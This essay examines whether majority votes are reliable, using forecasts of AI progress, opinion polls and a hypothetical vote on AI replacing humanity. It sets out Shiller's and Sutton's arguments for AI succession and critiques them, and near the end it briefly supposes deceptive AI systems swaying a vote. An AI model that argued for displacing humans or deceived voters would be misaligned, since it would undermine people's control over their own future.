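In general, when people forecast a number and then vote on whether it will pass a threshold, the majority is wrong if the threshold lies between their median forecast and the true figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast was excellent, but the majority would still have been wrong in a vote on whether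 the score would pass 40.5%. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, so the majority would have been wrong for any threshold between those two figures.

The same survey also asked some yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for the rating of models' ability to act autonomously. Both rose, so a majority vote would have been right. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. It did, so the majority would have been wrong. Epoch AI attributes this error mainly to forecasters underestimating how much AI could help people without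 expertise.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Its *Wave 2* (2025), conducted that August and September, covered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

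It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI used an internal model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that the solution answers the problem as the prize rules state it, but relies on a term that most experts leave out. Any doubt about whether AI had solved a prize problem ended on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

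A vote in 2025 on whether this would happen by 2027 would have failed among the experts, the superforecasters and the public alike. Even with a deadline of 2030, only about a quarter of the experts gave it at least an even chance. Many of those who gave low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. Their forecasts were therefore partly about the timing of the award. Others were mistaken about AI, arguing that the problems required a creativity that current methods couldn't produce.

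Average competence on the same question can also be above one half in one group and below it in another. The research organisation METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, judging length by the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked what the record would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. On a ballot asking whether AI would pass 3 hours and 5 minutes that year, the experts would have voted yes, correctly, and the public no.

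Groups of expert forecasters aren't reliably right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasting contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores by more than anyone else, and continued to do so in the second year, after machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The open crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was among the best calibrated. A group's record on other subjects may therefore be a poor guide to its competence on AI.

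Forecasters also sometimes overestimate technology. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. In a vote on whether the cost would fall below $6, both groups would have wrongly voted yes. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of at least thirty.

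### Forgotten successes

These crowds were more accurate than the surprises suggest. Many of the tournament's 38 questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen, and a majority vote would have been right on those. The crowd's median forecast was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although assuming that existing trends would continue did at least as well as the median.

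People rarely write articles about disasters that most people correctly thought unlikely. Suppose a crowd is right on 90 questions out of 100, and people are ten times as likely to remember a failure as a success. More than half of the cases they remember will be failures, so they will conclude that the crowd is less accurate than a coin flip.

The same selection affects published evidence. Caplan chose economics partly because it is a clear example of a politically important subject that the public understands poorly, and reports on forecasts focus on the biggest misses. The three yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's ratings don't have this problem, because the survey's organisers chose them before anyone knew the answers. The majority was right on two of them, but three questions are far too few to show how often majorities are wrong.

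## What surveys and arguments show about a replacement vote

Pollsters rarely ask whether AI should replace humanity. They usually ask whether human extinction would be bad, how likely AI is to cause it, or whether companies should build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. These opinions could all affect a person's vote on replacement, but none of them determines it.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report a survey question fairly close to the one in a replacement vote. In 2024 they asked 251 Americans whether it would be "good or bad if humanity went extinct" in the next 100 years, meaning that no human being would ever live again. About 66% said it would be bad, 7% good and 27% neither. In two earlier surveys, 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 people in China said it would be bad.

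Even if everyone who didn't answer "bad" had voted for replacement, replacement would have lost by about two to one. But the question wasn't about AI, and most participants assumed that a catastrophe would kill everyone and cause great suffering. Advocates of replacement usually imagine a gentler process, in which people live out their lives and each generation has fewer children. Participants thought a painless extinction would be less bad than a painful one, though still bad on average.

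Americans are also wary of building AI that could replace them. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 US adults read a description of superhuman AI, defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of these, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed that people can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute had an interest in the outcome because it also organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

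In the same poll, 65% called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of potential human extinction. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason, though some of them may have meant only that extinction is bad.

Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) reports that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy, while 49% opposed it. Rasmussen ran the survey with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Christian Post's *Survey* gives the sample as 1,496 people. Supporting this proposal isn't the same as supporting the replacement of humanity, since people could live under an AI government. But replacement might get many more votes if the ballot described it as a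 transfer of authority than if it mentioned extinction.

Other polls measure what people expect or fear. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 41% of 1,509 US adults were very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, and 25% were not concerned at all.

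Expectations also differ widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The audience's median answer was about 50%, but these people had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

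A person who expects AI to wipe out humanity might still vote for replacement. If they think people will lose control to AI anyway, they may prefer a planned and peaceful replacement to a violent one.

### How bad people think extinction would be

People's judgments about extinction depend heavily on what they have just read about the future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first found that 78% of 183 Americans considered human extinction bad. To find out how bad, they adapted a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

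Going from no deaths to 80% kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%. Someone who still thinks the last 20% makes the greater difference probably cares a lot about the loss of humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues describe this as finding extinction uniquely bad, and they tested whether different descriptions would make more people see it that way:

| What participants read | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | US participants who did |
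|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that survivors would have a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder contained almost nothing new to participants. It raised the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%, which means it raised their competence if that judgment is right and lowered it from 77% to 50% if it is wrong. Schubert and colleagues favour the view that it raised competence, because they think people tend to neglect long-term consequences. They also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This evidence is suggestive, but participants can also take a reminder as a hint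 about the answer the researchers expect.

The promise of a very good future is different because it changes the facts. A person can reasonably think that losing a very good future is much worse than losing an ordinary one. So the majorities in the first and last rows can both be right, even though they disagree.

These participants read about a good future for humans. The experiment didn't test whether extinction would seem less bad to people who were promised a good future without humans, which is what advocates of replacement offer.

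### The arguments for voting yes

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant quality of human ones, including consciousness, but without human vices such as cruelty. He adds the principle that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who will exist.

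Humans age, fall ill and hurt one another, and they need a lot of land and energy. If artificial beings could live much better lives on the same resources, Shiller's principle favours creating them instead of more humans. He concludes that replacing humanity would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

Shiller defends the principle by comparing it with a more familiar one. Most people agree that it would be wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small benefit now, even if the choice of policy also affects who is born. Shiller argues that it is hard to accept this while denying that we have a similar reason to make the future better.

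The argument depends heavily on what counts as a small sacrifice. Shiller thinks humanity could die out in relative comfort, with artificial companions for the last generation. But someone who wants grandchildren, or who cares a great deal about humanity continuing, would consider the sacrifice enormous. Many voters may also reject the assumption about consciousness. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that people could ever know whether they had created artificial minds.

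The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He gave four reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

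None of this shows that people should vote yes. If succession is inevitable, voting no won't prevent it, but succession could still be bad. A binding vote of all humanity would also be the kind of unified decision that Sutton thinks nobody can make.

Sutton gives reasons to welcome succession. He sees it as a great transition in the history of the universe, from living things that reproduce without understanding how they work to intelligence that its makers understand and can redesign. He also says of how things are now, "I think it’s pretty bad. So I’m open to change." But he says it is a choice whether to be proud of AI systems as humanity's offspring or horrified by them. If it is only a choice, the vote may have no correct answer.

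A 51% vote for replacement would bind the other 49%, and neither Shiller's argument nor Sutton's supports that. Shiller doesn't want to force replacement on people, and Sutton says that change should be voluntary.

### What a 90% vote against would show

Suppose a pollster asks a large sample the exact ballot question and 90% reject replacement. Average competence in the sample is then 0.9 if rejection is correct and 0.1 if it isn't, the same ambiguity that Goodin and Estlund discuss for vote counts. Asking more people wouldn't resolve it, because there is no known correct answer to compare their responses with.

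The poll could still provide some evidence if people formed their opinions in a way that responds to the truth. Suppose an undecided person is certain that 90% of people would reject replacement if it were bad, and thinks there is a 50% chance that as many would reject it if it were good. After seeing the poll, this person should put the chance that replacement is bad at two in three. But if they think that as many people would reject it either way, the poll should leave them undecided.

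Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of those who got at least 12 right, 79% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who got fewer than eight right. If knowing more about AI improves people's judgment, this difference favours caution.

52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, which made them one of the groups most in favour of it. They may know more about AI than other people, or they may have more to gain from it. Knowing more about AI does not settle how much the survival of humanity matters.

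### How a majority could wrongly vote yes

If replacement would be bad, a majority for it would need some explanation. Coleman and colleagues point out that people usually judge risks from experience, emotion or imagination, and that human extinction has no precedent. An electorate that approved replacement by mistake also could not learn from the result. But inexperience alone would only leave people guessing, so something else would have to bias them towards voting yes.

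A lack of warning signs could do this. As in Cato's model of rare signals, most people might see nothing wrong even if replacement would be a disaster. For example, AI systems might act exactly like happy people without feeling anything. If they replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy the better lives that Shiller promises. Shiller accepts that it is debatable whether an AI that acts like a person would also have experiences like one, and voters might get no sign of this problem.

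Missing the warning signs leads people to vote yes only if they are already fairly sympathetic to replacement. Suppose that 30% of voters would notice a sign if replacement were bad, and nobody would if it were good. A voter who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that replacement is good, and notices nothing, should raise that to about 14% and still vote no. To vote yes, the voter would have to start above about 41%. Current polls suggest that most people start well below that, though years of living with helpful AI could change their minds.

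Persuasion could change their minds too. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that cultural evolution will draw on existing ideas to build ideologies that justify replacing humanity. Emphasizing human cruelty and irrationality, for instance, makes the loss of humanity seem less dreadful. Sutton's view that the current situation is "pretty bad" would fit this pattern. But explaining why an idea spreads doesn't show that it is false.

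The technology writer Jerry Hildenbrand notes that anyone with an agenda can use AI to push it online, and that this only has to work a little to sway public opinion. A small effect would be enough to change the result of a close vote, but if 90% of voters opposed replacement, a campaign would have to change the minds of more than 40 in every 100 voters to win.

### How a majority could wrongly vote no

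If replacement would be good, the obvious explanation for a majority against it is that people are attached to humanity. Shiller compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own race or sex. People may also prefer the world as it is because they are used to it. These attachments already seem common, unlike the pull towards voting yes, so if yes is correct, average competence is probably well below one half today.

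A lack of evidence could make this worse. Even if some AI systems could have excellent lives, most people might never see convincing evidence of it, so voters who start out opposed to replacement would stay opposed. For now, the lack of evidence seems more likely to lead voters to reject replacement wrongly than to approve it wrongly.

Attachment to humanity may not be a bias. Most people would save their own child before a stranger's, and few would call this prejudice. Voters would have to decide, among other things, whether loyalty to humanity is more like loyalty to one's family or to one's race. An advocate who assumes replacement is right in order to call the attachment a bias can't then use that bias as evidence for replacement.

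People also have other reasons to oppose extinction. Coleman and colleagues' participants most strongly endorsed the reasons that it would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations and cause pain to the people who died. A gentle replacement that preserved human knowledge would avoid much of the pain and perhaps some of the loss. If people rejected it just as firmly, that would be better evidence that attachment explained their answers.

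### Majorities that accepted grave wrongs

History gives a more general reason to distrust majorities on moral questions. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that almost every past society did terrible things that many of its members thought were right. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they owned slaves and crucified people. Williams sees no good reason to think that the present generation is the first without such blind spots.

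Williams also argues that there are too many ways to go wrong for any society to avoid them all. Someone who is 95% confident in each of 15 independent moral opinions should put the chance that all 15 are correct at about 46%. Both arguments depend on moral realism, which Condorcet also assumed.

A society can be almost certain to be wrong about something even when each of its opinions is probably right. In Williams's example, each opinion is still 95% likely to be correct, so the arithmetic doesn't show that a majority would probably be wrong about replacement. To argue from Williams's history that competence is below one half, one would have to show that replacement belongs to a class of questions that majorities usually get wrong.

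The historical examples suggest that errors are likely when those harmed by a decision have no say in it, as was mostly true of the victims of slavery, conquest and religious persecution. In a replacement vote, living people could defend their own interests, but people not yet born couldn't, and AI systems probably couldn't either. Voters might wrongly approve replacement if they neglected future people, or wrongly reject it if they neglected AI systems.

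Williams notes that societies can err in opposite directions on the same moral question. If animals matter morally, slaughtering billions of them may be a catastrophe. A society can also impose serious burdens on people to protect beings that turn out not to matter. Replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would be an extreme case of the second error.

Because present opinions may be wrong, Williams recommends making policies easy to change. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which, if the states had ratified it, would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Williams argues that trying to make the policy irrevocable was reckless, because even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong. A completed replacement of humanity would be even harder to undo, whereas people who wrongly vote no can vote again. This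 difference makes a wrong yes vote more dangerous without making it more likely.

### If people's own wishes set the standard

All of these worries apply only if people can be mistaken about whether AI should replace them. If the correct answer depends only on what people want for themselves now, their competence is high by definition. Someone who wants humanity to continue and votes no has voted correctly. And if the majority's wishes determine the correct answer, the majority can't be wrong, as with the colour of the clubhouse.

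A more demanding standard is what people would want if they understood what replacement involved. Voters could be wrong by this standard, like some of Lau and Redlawsk's participants, who changed their choice of candidate when given full information. In Schubert and colleagues' experiment, a few sentences about the long-term future changed many answers, so people's first reactions to extinction may differ from their considered views.

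Some opinions are harder to change. Coleman and colleagues gave participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in weighing the probability of an event against its consequences. The lesson did not change how highly they ranked preventing extinction compared with issues such as healthcare and education. The ranking may reflect stable wishes, or the participants may not have applied the lesson.

If only the informed wishes of living people count, a large majority against replacement is probably right, unless most voters badly misunderstand what replacement would involve. Shiller would reject this standard because it leaves out the beings who would live in the future, and someone who opposes replacement for the sake of future humans should reject it for the same reason. If future beings count too, voters can know what they want for themselves and still choose the wrong answer.

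## Tests of competence that could be run before a vote

Goodin and Estlund point out that a 60–40 split fits an average competence of either 0.6 or 0.4. A poll before the vote, however large, can't show which is right, and neither can the vote itself. Some other kinds of evidence help, but each requires its own assumption.

### Why more votes don't help

Suppose that n independent voters all have the same competence, p, and that k of them vote yes. If yes is correct, the probability of these votes is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). If no is correct, it is (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k). An observer who doesn't know p has to average each expression over the possible values of p, weighting each value by how likely it seemed beforehand. Call this weight f(p), and suppose it is symmetric around one half, so that 0.6 seemed as likely as 0.4, and 0.9 as likely as 0.1. Then

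∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) f(p) dp = ∫ (1 − p)^k p^(n − k) f(p) dp,

because swapping p and 1 − p turns one side into the other and leaves f unchanged.

The votes are therefore equally probable whether yes or no is correct. By Bayes's rule, the count should not change the observer's confidence in yes. This is true for any number of voters and any margin.

Now suppose the observer has some trust in voters, and puts a probability of w on competence being above one half. The remaining 1 − w is spread below one half in a mirror image. Let A be the average probability of the votes when competence is above one half and the majority is right, and B the average when competence is above one half and the majority is wrong. When competence is below one half, A and B swap places. If yes and no seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand, the chance that the majority is right is

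(wA + (1 − w)B) / (A + B).

As the electorate grows and the vote shares stay the same, B becomes negligible beside A, and the chance that the majority is right tends to w. For example, suppose competence is either 0.6 or 0.4, and w is 80%. If ten people split six to four, the majority has a 62% chance of being right. If a hundred people split 60 to 40, the chance is 79.98%, and more votes cannot raise it above 80%.

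An observer who already has an opinion on the question should combine it with w. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that replacing humanity would be right, and who puts w, their trust in the voters, at 80%, should raise that 10% to about 31% after a huge electorate votes yes. It is therefore useful to measure w before a vote, since the votes don't measure it.

The proof assumes that the observer's beliefs about competence are the same whichever answer is correct. It also ignores who voted which way, which can be informative. Goodin and Estlund imagine a racially charged issue on which 90% of voters take one side, in an electorate that is 90% white. An observer would suspect that people voted by race rather than for the correct answer. Goodin and Estlund also discuss the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which let President Johnson use force in Vietnam. (They give the US Senate's vote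 as 98 to 2, but it was 88 to 2.) It is hard to believe that each senator had either a 98% or a 2% chance of being right. More probably, the senators all relied on false information from Johnson. A nearly unanimous vote on replacing humanity would raise a similar suspicion if most voters had asked the same few AI systems for advice.

### Grading voters without an answer key

Atkinson and Romeijn (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, use a jury's votes to estimate both the jurors' unknown competence and the probability that their verdict is right. If ten jurors unanimously find a defendant guilty, they calculate a 99.95% chance that the verdict is right. If a hundred jurors split 56 to 44, the chance is only 88%, even though the winning margin is 12 votes instead of 10, because a close vote suggests that the jurors found the case hard.

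This works because Atkinson and Romeijn treat every competence between one half and one as equally likely and rule out anything lower. If they had treated every competence between zero and one as equally likely, both figures would have been 50%.

Companies that pay people online to label images have a similar problem, since they often don't know the correct labels. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, estimate each worker's competence from how often pairs of workers agree. Suppose three workers are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time on two-option questions. If they err independently, the first two agree on 62% of questions, the first and third on 56%, and the last two on 54%. With enough questions, one can estimate the competences from these rates. But workers who are right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time agree just as often. Bonald and Combes prove that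 the competences can be recovered if at least three workers do better or worse than guessing and the average competence is above one half. Without the second condition, there are always two solutions.

Other methods break the tie with slightly different assumptions. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), researchers typically assume that every worker is right at least half the time, that the average worker is, or that one particular worker is. Under the last assumption, a single person whom everyone had good reason to trust would be enough to show which of the two solutions was correct, provided that this person and the others had answered many of the same questions.

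Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, also finds two solutions for any three independent judges, and chooses the one in which the judges are more accurate overall. In one experiment, three small neural networks sorted 20,000 US census records by whether the person had a job. On 3,015 of the records, exactly two of the three networks chose the rarer label, and this majority was wrong 71% of the time. The method estimated 73% without using any correct answers. So a record of many votes can show where majorities tend to go wrong, as long as the judges are accurate enough overall to justify choosing the solution that rates them higher.

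The assumption is reasonable for image labelling. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites evidence that online workers at worst answer at random. But Koriat's students did much worse than random on misleading lines, and nobody has shown that a vote on replacing humanity would be more like labelling images than like judging those lines.

In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, Mulligan proposes estimating every citizen's competence from a government record of how each one voted in past elections. A procedure called Q, which Eyal Baharad and colleagues developed, would give every citizen a provisional competence estimate and use these estimates to calculate how likely each past winner was to have been the correct choice. It would then find the competences that best fit those probabilities, and repeat both steps until the estimates stopped changing. More competent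 citizens would get more weight in the next election. Mulligan accepts that this would mean giving up a perfectly secret ballot.

Mulligan simulates seven voters in eleven elections. Two are right 25% of the time, two 50%, two 75% and one 90%. A simple majority makes the correct choice in six of the elections. Q estimates the voters' competences fairly well from the votes alone, though its estimate for the best voter is 99% rather than 90%. When votes are weighted by these estimates, the group makes the correct choice in all eleven.

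The same table of votes could also have come from a group that got all eleven elections wrong. If the other option had been correct each time, Q would still produce the same weights from those votes, even though the voter to whom it assigns 99% would have been wrong in every election.

Mulligan excludes this possibility by assuming that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and argues that if this were false, there would be no hope for good political decisions anyway. The assumption seems fair for politics as a whole, but we can't take it for granted on a single question that nearly everyone might get wrong. Even if Q identified the citizens with the best judgment on taxes and wars, they might have no special insight into replacement.

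### Questions with known answers

Testers could measure how often majorities are right on questions similar to the one on the ballot. They would choose a reference class, a set of similar questions with known answers, and draw questions from it at random. They would put these to a random sample of voters and count how many the majority answered correctly. If the majority was right on 85 questions out of 100, the best estimate of w would be 85%, with a margin of error from about 77% to 91%.

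The average voter's score would be the wrong measure, because a huge electorate can do worse than a single voter, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example of easy and difficult problems. Each question also needs a large sample. With 1,000 people, testers can be fairly confident whether most of the electorate would answer correctly only if the share of correct answers in the sample is above about 53% or below about 47%.

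In *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule*, Berger and Sales show how to run a similar test of competence on a real electorate. Nearly everyone wants the economy to grow, so if people vote partly on the economy, one can check whether their beliefs about it are accurate without taking sides on anything else. A vote that depends on abortion can't be used to test anyone's grasp of the facts, because voters disagree about abortion.

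Berger and Sales applied this to US presidential elections from 1980 to 2016, using yearly growth in average after-tax income. When incomes grew faster, people were more likely to vote for the party in power. Once the researchers accounted for what voters believed about the economy, the effect of actual growth almost disappeared, which suggests that growth changed votes by changing beliefs. Voters' opinions of the past year's economy correlated with actual growth at 0.67. The researchers estimate that, if voters had judged the economy at random, a different candidate would have won the popular vote in at least five of the ten elections.

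This is good evidence that voters can judge an economy they have just lived through. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge a future nobody has experienced, as a replacement vote would require.

A test could also use forecasts of AI progress, which are closer to the subject of the vote. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that nobody can check how well people forecast artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) until it arrives. It recommends frequent contests to forecast milestones six months to two years away. A contest that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 is a good precedent, because it identified people and methods that forecast much better than others.

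Forecasting contests don't always show which of two groups is more accurate. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the first 38 questions with known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. If the two groups disagree about a risk decades away, this record gives little reason to trust one over the other.

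The main difficulty is choosing a reference class. A replacement vote could be grouped with forecasts about AI, on which crowds have made some large mistakes, with decisions about whether to trust a new technology, or with moral questions about who counts. Each class could give a different value of w, and there is no rule for choosing among them. For moral questions, a tester would also have to use present opinions as the answer key. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so a tester could count past majorities that accepted it as mistaken. But if present majorities have blind spots, the key will contain the same errors as the voters' answers.

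In a related objection to voter exams, Mulligan says it is unclear whether knowing how a bill becomes law makes anyone a better judge of policy, or how to rate the competence of an expert economist who can't find Iraq on a map. An exam for a replacement vote would be even harder to write. It could test voters on what AI systems can do and how often their makers have kept their promises, but not on whether the systems are conscious, because nobody knows.

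### Better-informed voters with the same values

A tester can compare well-informed and poorly informed voters without knowing which way of voting is correct. The tester gives people a quiz about AI, asks about their values, and then compares how people with similar values but different quiz scores would vote.

Suppose 70% of less-informed people would vote for replacement, but only 40% of better-informed people with the same values would. If yes is correct, knowledge lowers competence from 70% to 40%. If no is correct, knowledge raises it from 30% to 60%. Anyone who thinks knowledge generally helps should therefore lean towards no, even if most of the electorate would vote yes.

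The test can work even when nobody's competence is above one half. If 80% of less informed voters and 60% of better informed voters favored yes, both groups would vote yes, but the lower support among the better informed would still be evidence for no. The tester has to assume only that learning more makes voters less likely to be wrong, not that they are right more often than wrong.

That assumption can fail too. The economists in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example knew far more about banks than the public did, and what they knew misled them.

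Surveys so far suggest that people who know more are more worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who were least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The Bryson Gillette poll found a similar pattern among the public. But neither comparison was limited to people with the same values. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their fear could have led them to learn more.

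Testers could give a random half of a sample several days of briefings on AI and then compare the views of the two halves, which would have similar values to begin with. The result would depend heavily on who wrote the briefings, so opponents and supporters of replacement could each write one. If both briefings moved people in the same direction, that would be fairly strong evidence that the information itself had changed their views. If each moved people towards its author's side, the experiment would mostly have measured persuasion.

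### Surprisingly popular answers

Asking people to predict how others will vote also sometimes shows that the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. On average, people therefore predicted more yes votes than there were. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, which in this case was no.

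They explain the rule with a simple model. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People know both percentages but don't know which case is true. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, someone inclined to say yes should put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and so predict 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, yes votes. Someone inclined to say no should put the chance at 20% and predict 66%.

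| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of yes votes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% |
| Popular answer | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Every prediction lies between 60% and 90%, because people are unsure which case is real. The actual share is either 60% or 90%, so comparing it with the predictions shows which case is real. A majority vote gives the same answer in both cases.

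Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes, with the same levels of confidence, although yes is correct on only one of them. People predict on average that 81% will vote yes on the question where yes is wrong and that 42% will on the question where it is right, so the surprisingly popular rule gives the correct answer to both.

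The rule would also pick the correct policy for Cato's voters, 30% of whom vote for policy L when it is correct and 10% when it isn't. Ideal voters would predict a vote share for L of about 21% in the first case and 19% in the second, so L would be surprisingly popular only when it was correct.

Prelec and colleagues found something similar when they asked art professionals to estimate the prices of artworks. Most artworks are cheap, so people guess low when they are unsure. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high estimate from 50% to about 25%.

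Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. So if a majority is wrong on 20 questions out of 100, the rule might still be wrong on about 16.

State capitals seem to suit these methods unusually well, since people who know the right answer often also know the common mistake. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 89 people who judged whether each US state's largest city was its capital. The majority was wrong on 24 of the 50 states. Choosing the answer of whichever side better predicted the group's average estimate was wrong on only two. This rule is also easy to explain to voters. In a further experiment with about 800 people, judgments improved more when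 people heard which side had been better at predicting others than when they heard what the majority thought.

Predicting events is harder. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the surprisingly popular rule on American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games:

| Group and events | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
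|---|---|---|
| All participants, 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Top scorers on a football quiz, same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| All participants, 110 election races | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Top scorers on a politics quiz, same races | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, same races | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Mostly basketball fans, 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

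Most of these differences are tiny. Among all participants, the rule beat the majority by a single election race. It did slightly better among people who had shown knowledge, and clearly worse among people who only claimed it. These results make sense if the rule works by finding a minority who know something, because nobody knows who will win next week's game in the way that some people know Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

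Researchers have also used language models as the voters. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), newer rules that account for how models' answers relate to one another almost always did better than majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. This result helps in choosing among rules, but it doesn't show that any of them would work on a question with no known answer.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) states that, in a large enough crowd, the surprisingly popular rule finds the correct answer even if the crowd is less accurate than a random choice. But the proof assumes that people interpret their own evidence correctly, so that each answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose yes gets 40% of the vote when it is correct and 60% when it is wrong, and people predict about 50%. The rule then picks the wrong answer every time.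 This could happen in a replacement vote if, for example, deceptive AI systems won more support than honest ones would.

Prelec and colleagues also say that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. The rule can uncover knowledge that only a minority has, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has.

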